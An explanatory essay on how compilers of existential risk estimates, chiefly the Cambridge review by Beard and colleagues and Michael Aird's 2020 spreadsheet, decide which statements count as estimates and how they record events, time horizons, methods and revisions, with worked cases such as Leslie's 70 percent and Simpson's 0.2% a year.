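# How compilations of existential risk estimates decide what to include and how to record it

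## What compilers of existential risk estimates have to decide

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. An estimate gives a probability, or a range of probabilities, for a described event, such as "a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100". A compilation is a list, table or database of estimates by different people or groups, and its compiler is whoever decides what to include and how to record it.

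*Databases of existential risk estimates*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, begins its history with three researchers who collected estimates between 2017 and 2020. Michael Aird, then at the research group Convergence Analysis, combined their collection with other estimates in a public spreadsheet. Wikipedia has a list that covers only AI. Compilers sometimes record the same statement differently, and sometimes one includes a statement that another leaves out.

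### Why nobody can check the numbers

Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that human extinction has no relative frequency, because it has never happened. The frequentist view bases probability on how often events have happened, so it is of little use here, unlike for house fires, where an insurer can count past cases. Nearly all scholars in the field accept the Bayesian view that a probability is a degree of belief, which its holder revises as evidence comes in.

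Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If a past disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so the historical record cannot include human extinction. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) discuss this effect, usually called the anthropic shadow, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*.

A forecaster's track record is little help in judging their estimates of existential risk. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, did significantly worse on events more than twelve months away, and they see no obvious way to work out how skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus cannot reward users for their answers to its question on human extinction by 2100, so it has to rely on them to answer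 in good faith.

A compiler therefore cannot remove poor estimates by waiting to see who was right. Readers can judge an estimate only by its wording, reasoning and date, which a compilation can easily leave out.

### The 2008 survey

For years one small survey supplied many of the figures in circulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire from the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, held in Oxford on 17–20 July of that year. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. The medians were:

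| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
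| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat these results with caution. They left out blank answers, though some respondents may have meant a blank as zero, and leaving out zeros can raise a median but never lower it. They also didn't report the number of respondents. According to Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review gives it as 13. So the 19% is the median answer of about a dozen people, all of whom had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risk.

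The survey was still widely cited. In 2018 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for better sources in a thread called *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*. The user had been telling people "~10% or 5-19%" and listed four sources, but only two were original. These were the survey and the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The other two were a Vox article that cited the survey and a report that cited both. One person who replied worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had published the survey, and knew of no other sources. Another pointed to Rowe and Beard's working paper, which had just appeared.

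Rowe and Beard record that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong also listed the survey among their sources for AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown risks in a 2015 report on twelve global risks. It was the only source they listed for unknown risks. Any rough agreement between the survey and the 2015 report may therefore partly reflect the same dozen guesses counted twice. Aird built the 2020 database partly to reduce reliance on the survey.

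### From a sentence to a row

A compiler of existential risk estimates first needs an inclusion rule, which is a written or unwritten test that a statement must pass. Many candidates are offhand remarks, figures that someone gives in passing in an interview or a comment, without a worked argument. The compiler then codes each included statement by recording it in fixed fields such as estimator, date, event, time horizon and probability.

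A figure in a long official report can be just as doubtful. Stern needed the 0.1% to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits, and Rowe and Beard say he picked a number that his audience would not find too low. They recorded it with that explanation. Aird's spreadsheet omits it, with a note that Stern did not mean it as an estimate. Beard and colleagues included Stern's figure but left out one by the risk researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, because they intended it only as an illustration. It is hard to draw a firm line between an illustration and a number chosen to suit a discount rate. Including and omitting such figures are both defensible, but readers need to know which rule the compiler used.

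Then there is the event. In the 2008 table the median for a natural pandemic falls from 60% to 0.05%, a factor of 1,200, as the event changes from a million deaths to extinction. CSER separates a hazard, something with the potential to cause harm, from the harm itself, which also depends on how vulnerable and exposed people are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts a similar distinction in symbols. Let C be a specified catastrophe and E an existential outcome. Then

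P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

where P(E | C) is the probability of E given that C has happened. A compiler who files an estimate of P(C) under existential risk has skipped the factor P(E | C), which may be tiny. The same compiler has also missed the last term, which covers cases such as a gradual, permanent loss of human agency with no single disaster along the way.

The event is vaguest for p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People often quote a p(doom) without specifying the event or the period. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) narrows the event when it takes a figure of over 95% for the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky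 from Wikipedia's list. It introduces the list as estimates of human extinction, but its footnote quotes Wikipedia's wider wording, "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

The time horizon is the period that an estimate covers, such as "by 2100" or "the next 100 years". Compilers can easily make small errors in recording it. Stern's 0.1% a year compounds to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, over a century. Rowe and Beard entered it as 10% "by the end of the century". Counting from 2006, that is only 94 years, which would give about 9%. Compilers have also disagreed over whether the 2008 survey's questions on single hazards had a time frame.

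An unconditional estimate is the probability that an event will happen, taking into account everything the estimator expects. A conditional estimate is the probability that it will happen if some stated condition holds. Rowe and Beard list a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom with a mean of 18% for an existential catastrophe from AI. That estimate is conditional, because Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. Some of the gap between the 18% and the 5% for AI from 2008 may come from this assumption, and some from comparing a mean with a median, rather than from growing alarm.

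Adding one word to a question can make the resulting estimate conditional. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers, with "unimpeded" added in brackets. The audience's median fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. But the audience was also self-selected, chose from bands instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the added word.

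Compilers have to interpret even an estimate that states no conditions. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", with people working to reduce the risk about as hard as they did when the estimator gave the figure. Aird reads the figures on the spreadsheet's main sheet as the chance that the outcome will actually occur, allowing for whatever people end up doing about it. These two probabilities differ if the estimator expected a vigorous response.

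A method tag is a field that records how someone produced an estimate, for example by survey, model or personal judgement. Without one, readers of a column of percentages can't tell the median of a dozen guesses from a rate worked out from the geological record. Estimates also differ in purpose, and Rowe and Beard say that figures meant for prediction need to be accurate, while those meant to rank risks or to get people working together can be much rougher. Leaving out the method and the purpose makes hedge drift more likely, which is the loss of a statement's qualifications as people repeat it. In a reply in the 2018 forum thread, Beard complained that commentators take a careful range and keep only its mean or one of its ends.

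Finally, when someone changes their estimate, the compiler can overwrite the old figure, add a second row, or keep the old figure and put the change in a note. Overwriting loses the earlier estimate, and adding a row means that person is counted twice in any average.

### John Leslie's 70 percent

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, published *The End of the World*, a book on the risk of human extinction, in 1996. In it he put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 percent". In the spreadsheet, Aird has this row:

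| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimator | John Leslie |
| Date | 1996 |
| What is estimated | Risk of extinction over the next five centuries |
| Estimate | At or above 30% |
| Source | 2002 edition of the book |
| Has the compiler properly read the source? | No |
| In Beard and colleagues' appendix? | Yes |

It is a careful piece of coding, and it still took a judgement in nearly every field.

Whether the sentence counts as an estimate depends on how much of it is quoted. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of the book in Times Higher Education by the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, quotes a longer stretch, in which Leslie "feels inclined to say" that the probability is this high. The quotation in the spreadsheet's notes starts after those words, which make the sentence sound more like a feeling than a result. Still, Leslie wrote it in a book on this subject, after two chapters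 on the separate dangers, so it is hardly an offhand remark, and I suspect most compilers would include it.

The event is the easiest field to fill in, because Leslie wrote "extinction". The compiler did convert Leslie's chance of survival into a risk of extinction. The conversion is valid, since humanity either lasts the five centuries or does not, but it makes the estimate read as a warning, although Leslie called the chance of survival "encouragingly high".

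A survival chance "as high as" 70% means a risk of at least 30%, so the entry gives the probability as "at or above" 30%. It leaves out the "perhaps" in the original estimate. Anyone who needs a single number for a chart will probably write 30%, the lowest risk that the entry allows.

Leslie's estimate covers 500 years, so comparing it with an estimate for 2100 requires an assumption about how the risk is distributed over that period. Leslie stated no condition, and the estimate is on the sheet for unconditional estimates. The row gives the date of first publication but cites a later edition.

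The spreadsheet has no field for method, and Leslie's would be difficult to record in one. Leslie (1996) explained in *The end is nigh*, an article published a month before the book, that he had first put the risk at about 5%, a "guesstimate" from the known dangers, and then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument. According to this argument, if humanity dies out soon, people alive today have an ordinary place in history, since roughly one in ten of all humans so far are alive now. If humanity lasts for many more centuries or spreads through the galaxy, they are among a tiny early fraction, perhaps one in 10,000. An observation favours the hypothesis that makes it less surprising, so on this reasoning the risk of early extinction goes up.

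Bayes' rule shows how far Leslie's figure was from a calculation. Raising 5% to 40% means multiplying the odds by about 13. His own illustration, one in ten against one in 10,000, would multiply them by 1,000 and raise 5% to about 98%. He did not show how he arrived at the smaller increase. Bracewell similarly complained that Leslie declined to combine the separate risks mathematically in the book, although actuaries do this routinely. Beard and colleagues discuss Leslie under the doomsday argument. "Personal judgement, influenced by the doomsday argument" would be more accurate, but few method fields have room for that.

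The February article also raises the problem of revision. Its 40% and the book's 30% or more appeared a month apart, and the order of publication does not settle which Leslie wrote last. Three years later, the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) said humans had "a good chance" of surviving five centuries but gave no number. The spreadsheet has one row for all three statements. Its entry, "at or above 30%", is compatible with the article's 40%, but an entry of "30%" would not have been.

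### A yardstick from other sciences

In medicine and other fields that pool many studies, this kind of work is called systematic review and has rules. Reviewers write down where they will search and with which terms, so that someone else can repeat the search. They write the inclusion rule before they start sorting studies, and report what they excluded and why. Two people then code each study independently, compare their entries and settle any differences, with a third person if needed.

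These rules would show where the compiler used judgement, though they cannot make a guess about extinction any better founded. One coder might well record Leslie's sentence as "30%" and the other as "at or above 30%", and they would have to discuss the difference. A written search plan that covered newspapers and magazines might have turned up the 40%, and with a written rule on revisions the coders would have known what to do with it.

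## The academic review of 2017–2020 and its record of methods

At the start of CSER's history, SJ Beard (who then published as Simon Beard), Thomas Rowe and James Fox set out to compare the methods people use to put numbers on existential risk, not to build a database. The comparison required collecting the numbers, each with its method and evidence. Rowe and Beard released a first version in July 2018, with 32 entries under 11 hazards. The finished paper by Beard and colleagues appeared online on 3 December 2019 and in the journal *Futures* in 2020. Its appendix has 67 claims about 13 hazards.

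These claims come from far fewer than 67 publications. Beard and colleagues numbered their sources separately for each hazard, so the 2008 survey of a dozen conference participants is sources 9, 19, 30, 41 and 56. They report that 45% of their 66 sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion. The 2008 survey accounts for five of these about 30 sources.

### How they searched and what they admitted

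Rowe and Beard started from three catalogues: a list of resources that the security expert Bruce Schneier compiled in 2015, the bibliography of Pamlin and Armstrong's report on twelve global risks, and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated system for finding relevant publications. They then followed up the works cited in what they found, and asked colleagues. In the 2018 forum thread *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, Beard also invited readers to suggest sources they had missed. At least one source in the final review came from that thread, Source 16, which is a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman about unpublished forecasts. In those forecasts, superforecasters gave a median chance of 2% that a state would kill at least one person with a nuclear weapon before 2021.

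Rowe and Beard name their starting points but give no search terms or dates, so nobody could repeat the search exactly. The starting points also influenced the result. Pamlin and Armstrong's report, one of the starting points, supplies ten of the 32 entries in the 2018 version, including the only ones under ecological catastrophe, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown risks.

Beard and colleagues did not set out their inclusion rule in one place, but their notes on what they left out show most of it. A claim had to contain a probability. They excluded a model of nuclear war by Seth Baum and colleagues because it mapped the routes to war but did not give an overall figure. They also excluded a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations, because its answer depended on a number of civilisations that it did not estimate. The estimator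 also had to mean the figure seriously, which ruled out Tonn and Stiefel's illustrative figure.

The review was much less strict about which events an estimate could cover. It included estimates of human extinction, civilisational collapse and "any major catastrophe commonly associated with these things". It also included scenarios with no stated severity if researchers in the field had shown interest in them.

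### Why asteroid impacts appear beside extinction

Beard and colleagues define the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and they set out to study only how people estimate the probability. CSER gives two more reasons for focusing on hazards: the field had mostly studied them, and it is clearer what the probability of a hazard refers to. This focus suits a study of methods, because an astronomer's way of calculating the chance of an impact is worth comparing with other methods whether or not the impact would kill everyone.

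Rowe and Beard's collection is hard to use as a list of existential risks because it mixes them with estimates of other outcomes. Under asteroids, it lists NASA's estimate of a 1 in 63,000 chance that the object 2013 TV135 would hit the Earth with about 60 times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever detonated. The next entry is the astronomer Clark Chapman's estimate of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an extinction-level impact. Under climate change, the collection lists a 5% chance that warming will stay below 2°C by 2100. This is the probability of a good outcome, so a reader who sorted the estimates by size would mistakenly place it among the smaller risks.

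Rowe and Beard were aware of the problem. They begin the section on nuclear war, for instance, by warning that only some nuclear wars would cause a nuclear winter, the main way such a war could lead to an existential catastrophe. But someone who copies a single row can easily leave the warning out.

Pamlin and Armstrong's figures give an idea of how much the choice of event matters. They used "infinite impact" for an outcome in which everyone dies or civilisation collapses and never recovers, and "infinite threshold" for an event that could start a chain leading there. For most risks they estimated both. The figures are for the next 100 years, except for climate change, where they are for the next 200:

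| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 50,000 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 67 |

Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change are equally likely in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column climate change is a hundred times as likely as a pandemic. A compiler who used the wrong column would get the ranking of the risks wrong as well as their probabilities.

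### The ten methods

Beard and colleagues sorted the ways of producing an estimate into ten methods. They found that no method was best overall, and recommended wider use of structured ways of questioning experts. Seth Baum also counts ten methods in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, which introduces a reply to the review. The ten methods are listed below, each with an estimate from the review if the review includes one.

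- Analytical approaches argue from general considerations, such as humanity's place in history, without evidence about any particular threat. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the doomsday argument to put the chance of extinction within 5,100 years at less than 2.5%.
- Extrapolation and toy modelling turn the record of past events into a rate, or extend it with a simple formula. Troy Day and colleagues counted about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years, which makes 4% a year.
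- Fault trees work backwards from a disaster through the combinations of events that could cause it. Anthony Barrett and colleagues were 90% confident that the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was between 0.001% and 7% a year.
- Bayesian networks also map causes, but each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading up to it. Nobody had yet used one to estimate existential risk.
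- Adapting large-scale models means adjusting an existing scientific model to study extreme outcomes. Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan amended climate projections and found a 5% chance of more than 5°C of warming within eight decades.
- Individual subjective opinion is one person's judgement. The astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century.
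- Aggregated opinion surveys combine many people's judgements, usually by taking the median. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers, whose median was 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction.
- Weighted aggregation gives some people's judgements more weight, for example those with the best forecasting record. The reviewers found no estimate of existential risk that used it.
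- Enhanced solicitation tries to improve experts' judgements through training, discussion or repeated rounds of questions. Pamlin and Armstrong, who held workshops with experts, arrived in this way at the 0.005% for nuclear war in the table above.
- Prediction markets let people trade on an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. The reviewers' example is Metaculus, where the median for human extinction by 2100 was 1% in February 2018.

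Some sources could be classified under more than one method. In 2018 Rowe and Beard described Metaculus as a site that combines users' predictions and gives more weight to users with a good record. This is weighted aggregation, one of the two methods for which the final paper gives no estimate. Beard and colleagues also discuss superforecasting under both weighted aggregation and enhanced solicitation. A reader who filters a compilation by method would get different results depending on where such sources were placed.

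### What a method record adds to the number

Readers can use a method tag to see how they could check an estimate. Anyone can recount the influenza pandemics behind the 4%, but they would have to ask Rees how he arrived at even odds. The tag also helps readers avoid reading too much into decimal places. For example, the 2018 version tags Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.00003% for supervolcanoes as expert opinion, even though supervolcanoes have a geological record.

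Two estimates with the same tag can differ widely. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and then the virologist Ron Fouchier, estimated the chance that laboratory research on influenza viruses would start a pandemic. They used the same toy model, multiplying the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads. Their results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

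In the 2018 version each entry has a free-text field for methodology, which here shows why the two estimates differ. According to Rowe and Beard, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the past record of high-containment laboratories, which had four infections in just under 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5–60% chance of spread to get roughly 0.01–0.1% a year. Fouchier objected that this record did not reflect the safety measures in the laboratories that do such work. He reduced both factors and arrived at at most 3 in a trillion per worker per year. He assumed one of the reductions, a factor of ten, because nobody knew how much safer the measures made the work. Without the methodology field, a reader might take the smaller number for the more precise measurement.

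The record can also show that estimates are not independent. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear deterrence, counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, or 6% a year. He put the chance that such an event becomes a full crisis at one in three, the chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon at 10–50%, and the chance that this leads to full-scale war also at 10–50%. Together, these give a 0.02–0.5% chance of full-scale war each year. Hellman later published a figure of 10% for the next century that drew on this analysis, and Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from it. So three of the five entries on nuclear war in the 2018 version rely on the same count. Hellman left the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 out of that count, apparently to avoid seeming alarmist.

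Finally, a written-out calculation lets readers catch copying errors. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from research on dangerous pathogens. They started with a 0.002–0.1% chance that an accident in the United States starts a pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, and guessed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. The result is between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

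Aird (2020) included this estimate in the community spreadsheet. In a copy dated 20 May 2020, the upper end is 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too high. It is unclear whether the error began in the final appendix, the spreadsheet or the copy. Aird suggests in a note that the estimate is probably about natural pandemics only, though it might include accidental releases. Rowe and Beard's account of the calculation shows that the estimate is about laboratory research.

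### What the review left out

Aird's spreadsheet has a column for whether each estimate appears in the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review. In the May 2020 copy, the entry is "No" for four of the 12 rows on total risk and six of the nine rows on AI.

Several of these rows come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six and the risk from AI at about one in ten. The review was already online when the book came out, which explains why these rows are missing from it. Four of the six missing rows on AI also date from 2020, so the same explanation works for them.

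That explanation does not work for the other two, which are remarks by the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano in interviews from 2014 and 2019. Nor does it work for articles by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. One from 2017 put the risk of extinction in the next century at probably 3% or more, and others from 2016 dealt with nuclear war and climate change. Beard and colleagues had no rule against informal sources, since they accepted a forum comment. But a search that starts from bibliographies will mostly find publications that other authors cite, and people working on AI risk often gave their figures in conversation.

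### Did the 2008 survey have a time frame?

Aird checked some of the appendix's estimates against the original sources. Aird's notes on seven rows from the 2008 survey quote the appendix's remark about the single-hazard questions: "Note that for these predictions no time frame was given." Aird thinks this is incorrect but isn't certain, and records the estimates as "by 2100".

Aird is right. Sandberg and Bostrom write in the opening sentence of their report that they asked participants for the chance of different types of disaster "before 2100". Their table repeats the date only in its last row, on the overall risk of extinction, so someone who read only the table could easily conclude that the other rows had no time frame. Rowe and Beard correctly recorded the survey's 5% for AI as a probability "before 2100" in 2018, so the mistake must have come in later.

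The period the estimates cover changes their meaning considerably. If the 5% estimate covered all future time, the risk up to 2100 could be no more than 5% and might be much less.

### Is Simpson's 0.2% about extinction?

Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) presents a new version of the doomsday argument. In the abstract, he sums up humanity's prospects for the coming century as "a global catastrophic risk of 0.2% per year". Aird quotes this sentence and notes that Beard and colleagues seem to treat the figure as a risk of extinction. From the abstract alone, the natural reading is Aird's, that the figure refers to global catastrophe, which need not kill everyone.

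This time the appendix is right. In the body of the paper Simpson writes of "an extinction risk of 0.2% per year" and plots the probability of human extinction by date. The mathematics points the same way, because it concerns the number of people still to be born. If r people have been born so far, the probability that at most B more will ever be born is

B / (B + r)

Simpson takes r as about 100 billion and assumes 140 million births a year. A century would then add 14 billion people, and the formula gives 14/114, or about 12%. This is the probability that births end within the century, so it excludes global catastrophes whose survivors go on having children.

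The reviewers were less careful with the number. Allowing for uncertainty about r, Simpson estimates a 13% chance that humanity will not survive the 21st century. The 0.2% a year is a rounded approximation of this forecast. Compounded over 100 years, it comes to about 18%, the figure in the May 2020 copy of the spreadsheet. Beard and colleagues, in the text of their paper, give Simpson's estimate as 20% over the next century, apparently by multiplying 0.2% by 100. Simpson's 13% covers only the 84 or so years then left in the century, but by the same formula a full 100 years would add only a percentage point or two.

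In the spreadsheet column where Aird recorded having properly read the source, the entry is "Yes" for the survey and "No" for Simpson, which hints at whose reading to trust.

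## Which statements the community database of 2020 counted as estimates

Beard and colleagues gathered estimates to compare the methods behind them, whereas Aird wanted the estimates themselves. On 15 April 2020, in *Database of existential risk estimates*, he announced a spreadsheet for every quantitative estimate of existential risk he could find. It would also include estimates of similarly extreme outcomes, such as a fall in the expected value of the long-term future. *The importance and challenges of estimating existential risk*, a conference session proposal from around June that year, gives the number collected as about 70.

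### Why Aird wanted more numbers

The main reason was the 2008 survey. Aird thought most readers of *Database of existential risk estimates* had probably already seen the survey's figures, and he believed those figures had played a part in his change of career. He worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already heard even if there is little reason to trust it. He also worried about information cascades, in which people repeat a figure because others have. He expected Ord's new figures to take over the survey's role, perhaps for another dozen years.

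Aird's remedy was to show readers many estimates at once. He hoped this would "throw anchors in many directions", so that their effects would partly cancel out, and that readers would notice how much the estimators disagreed. He also put a link to a blank version of the spreadsheet first, so that readers could write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

He thought the estimates were better than nothing, and better than words like "plausible", but not good. He warned that many were quick guesses, that it was often hard to tell what they were about, and that the people who make them tend to be unusually worried about existential risk.

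### Who decides, and what a row records

Anyone can propose an entry by leaving a comment in the spreadsheet. On its front sheet, Aird promises to check the comments regularly and copy in relevant ones, and he asks readers to point out estimates he has misread. CSER writes that anyone can add to the spreadsheet but that Aird remains its reviewer and curator. Having one curator falls short of the two independent coders of a systematic review, though readers can at least object to a row in public.

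Leslie's row, set out earlier, shows seven of the eight standard columns, including the questions "Have I properly read the source myself?" and "Is this estimate included in Beard et al.'s appendix?". The eighth is for other notes.

The two questions are more useful when read together. In the copy of 20 May 2020, Aird answered "No" to the first for seven of the 12 rows on total risk. All seven are in the appendix, and across the main sheet, every estimate for which he answered "No" was one that Beard and colleagues had already listed. He answered "Sort-of" for four rows taken from online models, which are not in the appendix. So he had generally read or watched the interviews and forum posts himself, while many of the books and journal articles came to him second-hand. Aird therefore checked the academic rows less, which matters for readers who trust them more because they look more respectable.

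The database has no column for the method used to produce an estimate. Aird refers readers to the appendix for that, which works for a published model or survey. For interviews and forum posts that the appendix does not cover, any information about how someone arrived at a figure has to go in the notes.

### Offhand remarks, with the doubts in the notes

Stuart Armstrong's entry for the chance of humanity not surviving AI is "50, 40, or 33%". It comes from a 2014 video interview, probably Danaylov's *Stuart Armstrong* (2014). According to Aird's notes, Armstrong first indicated a two-thirds chance of survival (a 33% risk), then changed this to 50% for an "actually superintelligent" AI (a 50% risk) and 60% for AI in general (a 40% risk). The 50% and 40% risks are therefore answers to different questions, although the "or" in the entry suggests that all three figures answer the same one. Aird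 also notes that Armstrong might have meant either extinction or existential catastrophe more broadly, and that he said the number "fluctuates a lot".

In *xrisk questions*, a file made from a later version of the database, Aird's note adds that the 2014 figures are notably higher than an estimate Armstrong gave in 2020. Aird concludes that either Armstrong had become somewhat more optimistic or at least one of the estimates did not reflect a stable belief. The second possibility applies to any figure made up on the spot.

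Paul Christiano said as much about his own. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he gave a figure of about 10% and called it "kind of a random number". He added that if the interviewer asked again, the answers would all be different. Aird entered the 10% and put both remarks in the notes. (Christiano restated his views in 2023.)

The uncertainty about the number is not the only difficulty with Christiano's row. His 10% is the amount by which the risk of failing to align AI, meaning failing to make it pursue what people want, reduces the expected value of the future. If p is the probability of failure and L is the share of the future's value that a failure would destroy, then

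expected loss = p × L

An expected loss of 10% means a 10% chance of failure if failure would destroy everything, but a 20% chance if it would destroy half. Aird correctly describes Christiano's figure as a loss in the column for what is estimated. But the column for the estimate itself shows only "~10%", the same as for Ord's probability of an existential catastrophe.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave his estimate in a forum comment in July 2020, during a question-and-answer session about a podcast episode. When someone asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, he replied that he currently put the probability between 0.1% and 1%. The entry in *xrisk questions* quotes his reply and gives no reasoning. Although the setting was informal, the estimate has a clear event and time horizon, unlike Armstrong's, because the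 question specified both.

James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next 100 years at 0.05%, a 200th of Ord's figure. He wrote that he gave the number largely to show how far he disagreed with Ord, and asked readers not to take it very seriously because he thought nobody had enough information to make a sensible estimate. Aird quotes these remarks in the notes and adds that the figure covers only one route to catastrophe. He also mentions that the AI researcher Rohin Shah had criticised some of its inputs and offered much higher estimates of his own.

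Of these cases, Fodor's number is the most similar to the illustrative figure by Tonn and Stiefel that Beard and colleagues left out. But Fodor worked through the considerations behind his number, and it would not show his disagreement unless it roughly matched his view. On that reading, Aird was right to include it, and "offhand" is the wrong word for it.

Some entries are based on looser statements. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in an interview that he was fairly confident his estimate would be in double digits. He then called 33% and 50% "two obvious Schelling points", meaning answers that people settle on because they stand out, and guessed that his own was somewhere in between. *xrisk questions* records this as 33–50%, so both ends of the range were chosen for being memorable. Another entry, "more than 20%", comes from a forum comment whose writer thought it "fairly likely(>20%)"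 that sentient life would survive for billions of years. The writer gave the figure to explain "fairly likely", and it is the probability of a good outcome.

In at least two rows, Aird worked out the estimate himself. Peter McIntyre of 80,000 Hours had put the chance of a significant nuclear war at 2–20%. Aird multiplied this by 30% to estimate how much that risk reduces humanity's future potential, and entered 0.6–6%. He did the same with Roman Duda's figures for extreme climate change, multiplying 0.5–10% by about 20% to get about 0.1–2%. In the notes, Aird shows both calculations and says he may have misinterpreted the authors. The database does not record McIntyre or Duda as stating the results.

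### A prediction without a number

On 21 July 2020 a forum user, Pablo Stafforini, suggested adding a statement by the physicist Frank Tipler from William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation*: "Personally, I now think we humans will be wiped out this century." Aird added the quotation the same day but left the estimate column blank.

Aird explained why in the comments on *Database of existential risk estimates*. One could read Tipler as giving a probability above 50%, but people who say "I think X will happen" do not always mean that X is more likely than not. They may only mean that others should pay more attention to it. Aird was also less confident that people who give no number have thought for more than a few seconds about exactly what they are predicting and how likely it is. Tipler, for example, might have meant extinction or only the end of civilisation as we know it. Aird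 conceded that people who do give numbers may not have thought about this either, and that he could be wrong about all of it.

The first reason is convincing, because if Aird had written "more than 50%", readers would have seen a figure that Tipler never gave. The second is weaker, because it applies almost as well to Christiano's 10% or Tallinn's range. Leaving the estimate blank also means that anyone who plots or averages the column will leave out Tipler, one of the most pessimistic people in the database, but include Martin Rees, who said "no better than fifty-fifty". Whether each is counted therefore depends partly on how he happened to word his pessimism.

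### Where the database drew the line

In September 2020 Stafforini posted a combined forecast by users of the forum LessWrong, with a median date of January 2047 for human-level AI. Aird did not enter it in the database because it did not directly estimate the chance of a catastrophe. He thought that forecasts of this kind, often called AI timelines, should have their own spreadsheet.

He left out asteroid impact rates on the same grounds. When a commenter asked whether the numbers in the database were really probabilities, Aird mentioned figures in the form "every x years", several of which are in Beard and colleagues' appendix. He thought none of them were in the database, but said the main reason was that they were typically rates for impacts of a certain size, which might not cause an existential catastrophe, rather than their format. The database does include Ord's estimate of one in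 a million for an asteroid or comet by 2120, because that is the chance of an existential catastrophe, not just of an impact.

This makes the main sheet much easier to use as a list of existential risks than the Cambridge review. The rest of the spreadsheet is less strict about what it includes, with separate sheets for conditional estimates and for "somewhat less extreme outcomes". The second of these lists more than 40 of the review's numbered sources without their figures, because Aird had not taken the time to enter them and thought such estimates were easier to find elsewhere. But it does include Ord's estimate of a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, which is effectively an AI timeline forecast.

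The May 2020 copy also has a list of sources that Aird had left out or not yet read, and he gives reasons in scattered notes as well. Some of the omissions are:

| Statement | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Andrew Critch, in an interview: 99.99% chance that an asteroid will not make humanity extinct | Critch probably "threw that number out there to make a point", and the exact event was unclear |
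| Estimates on a whiteboard at the Future of Humanity Institute, photographed in 2014 | Unclear how seriously the staff meant them |
| John Halstead's figures in a report for Founders Pledge | Apparently a mixture of illustrations and other people's estimates |
| Adam Gleave's chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm" | Unclear whether this was the chance of harm or of a risk, and how much harm |
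| Online survey of 395 people in the United States: median 5% for extinction within 100 years | Less interest in the general public's estimates, and Aird had not read the report |
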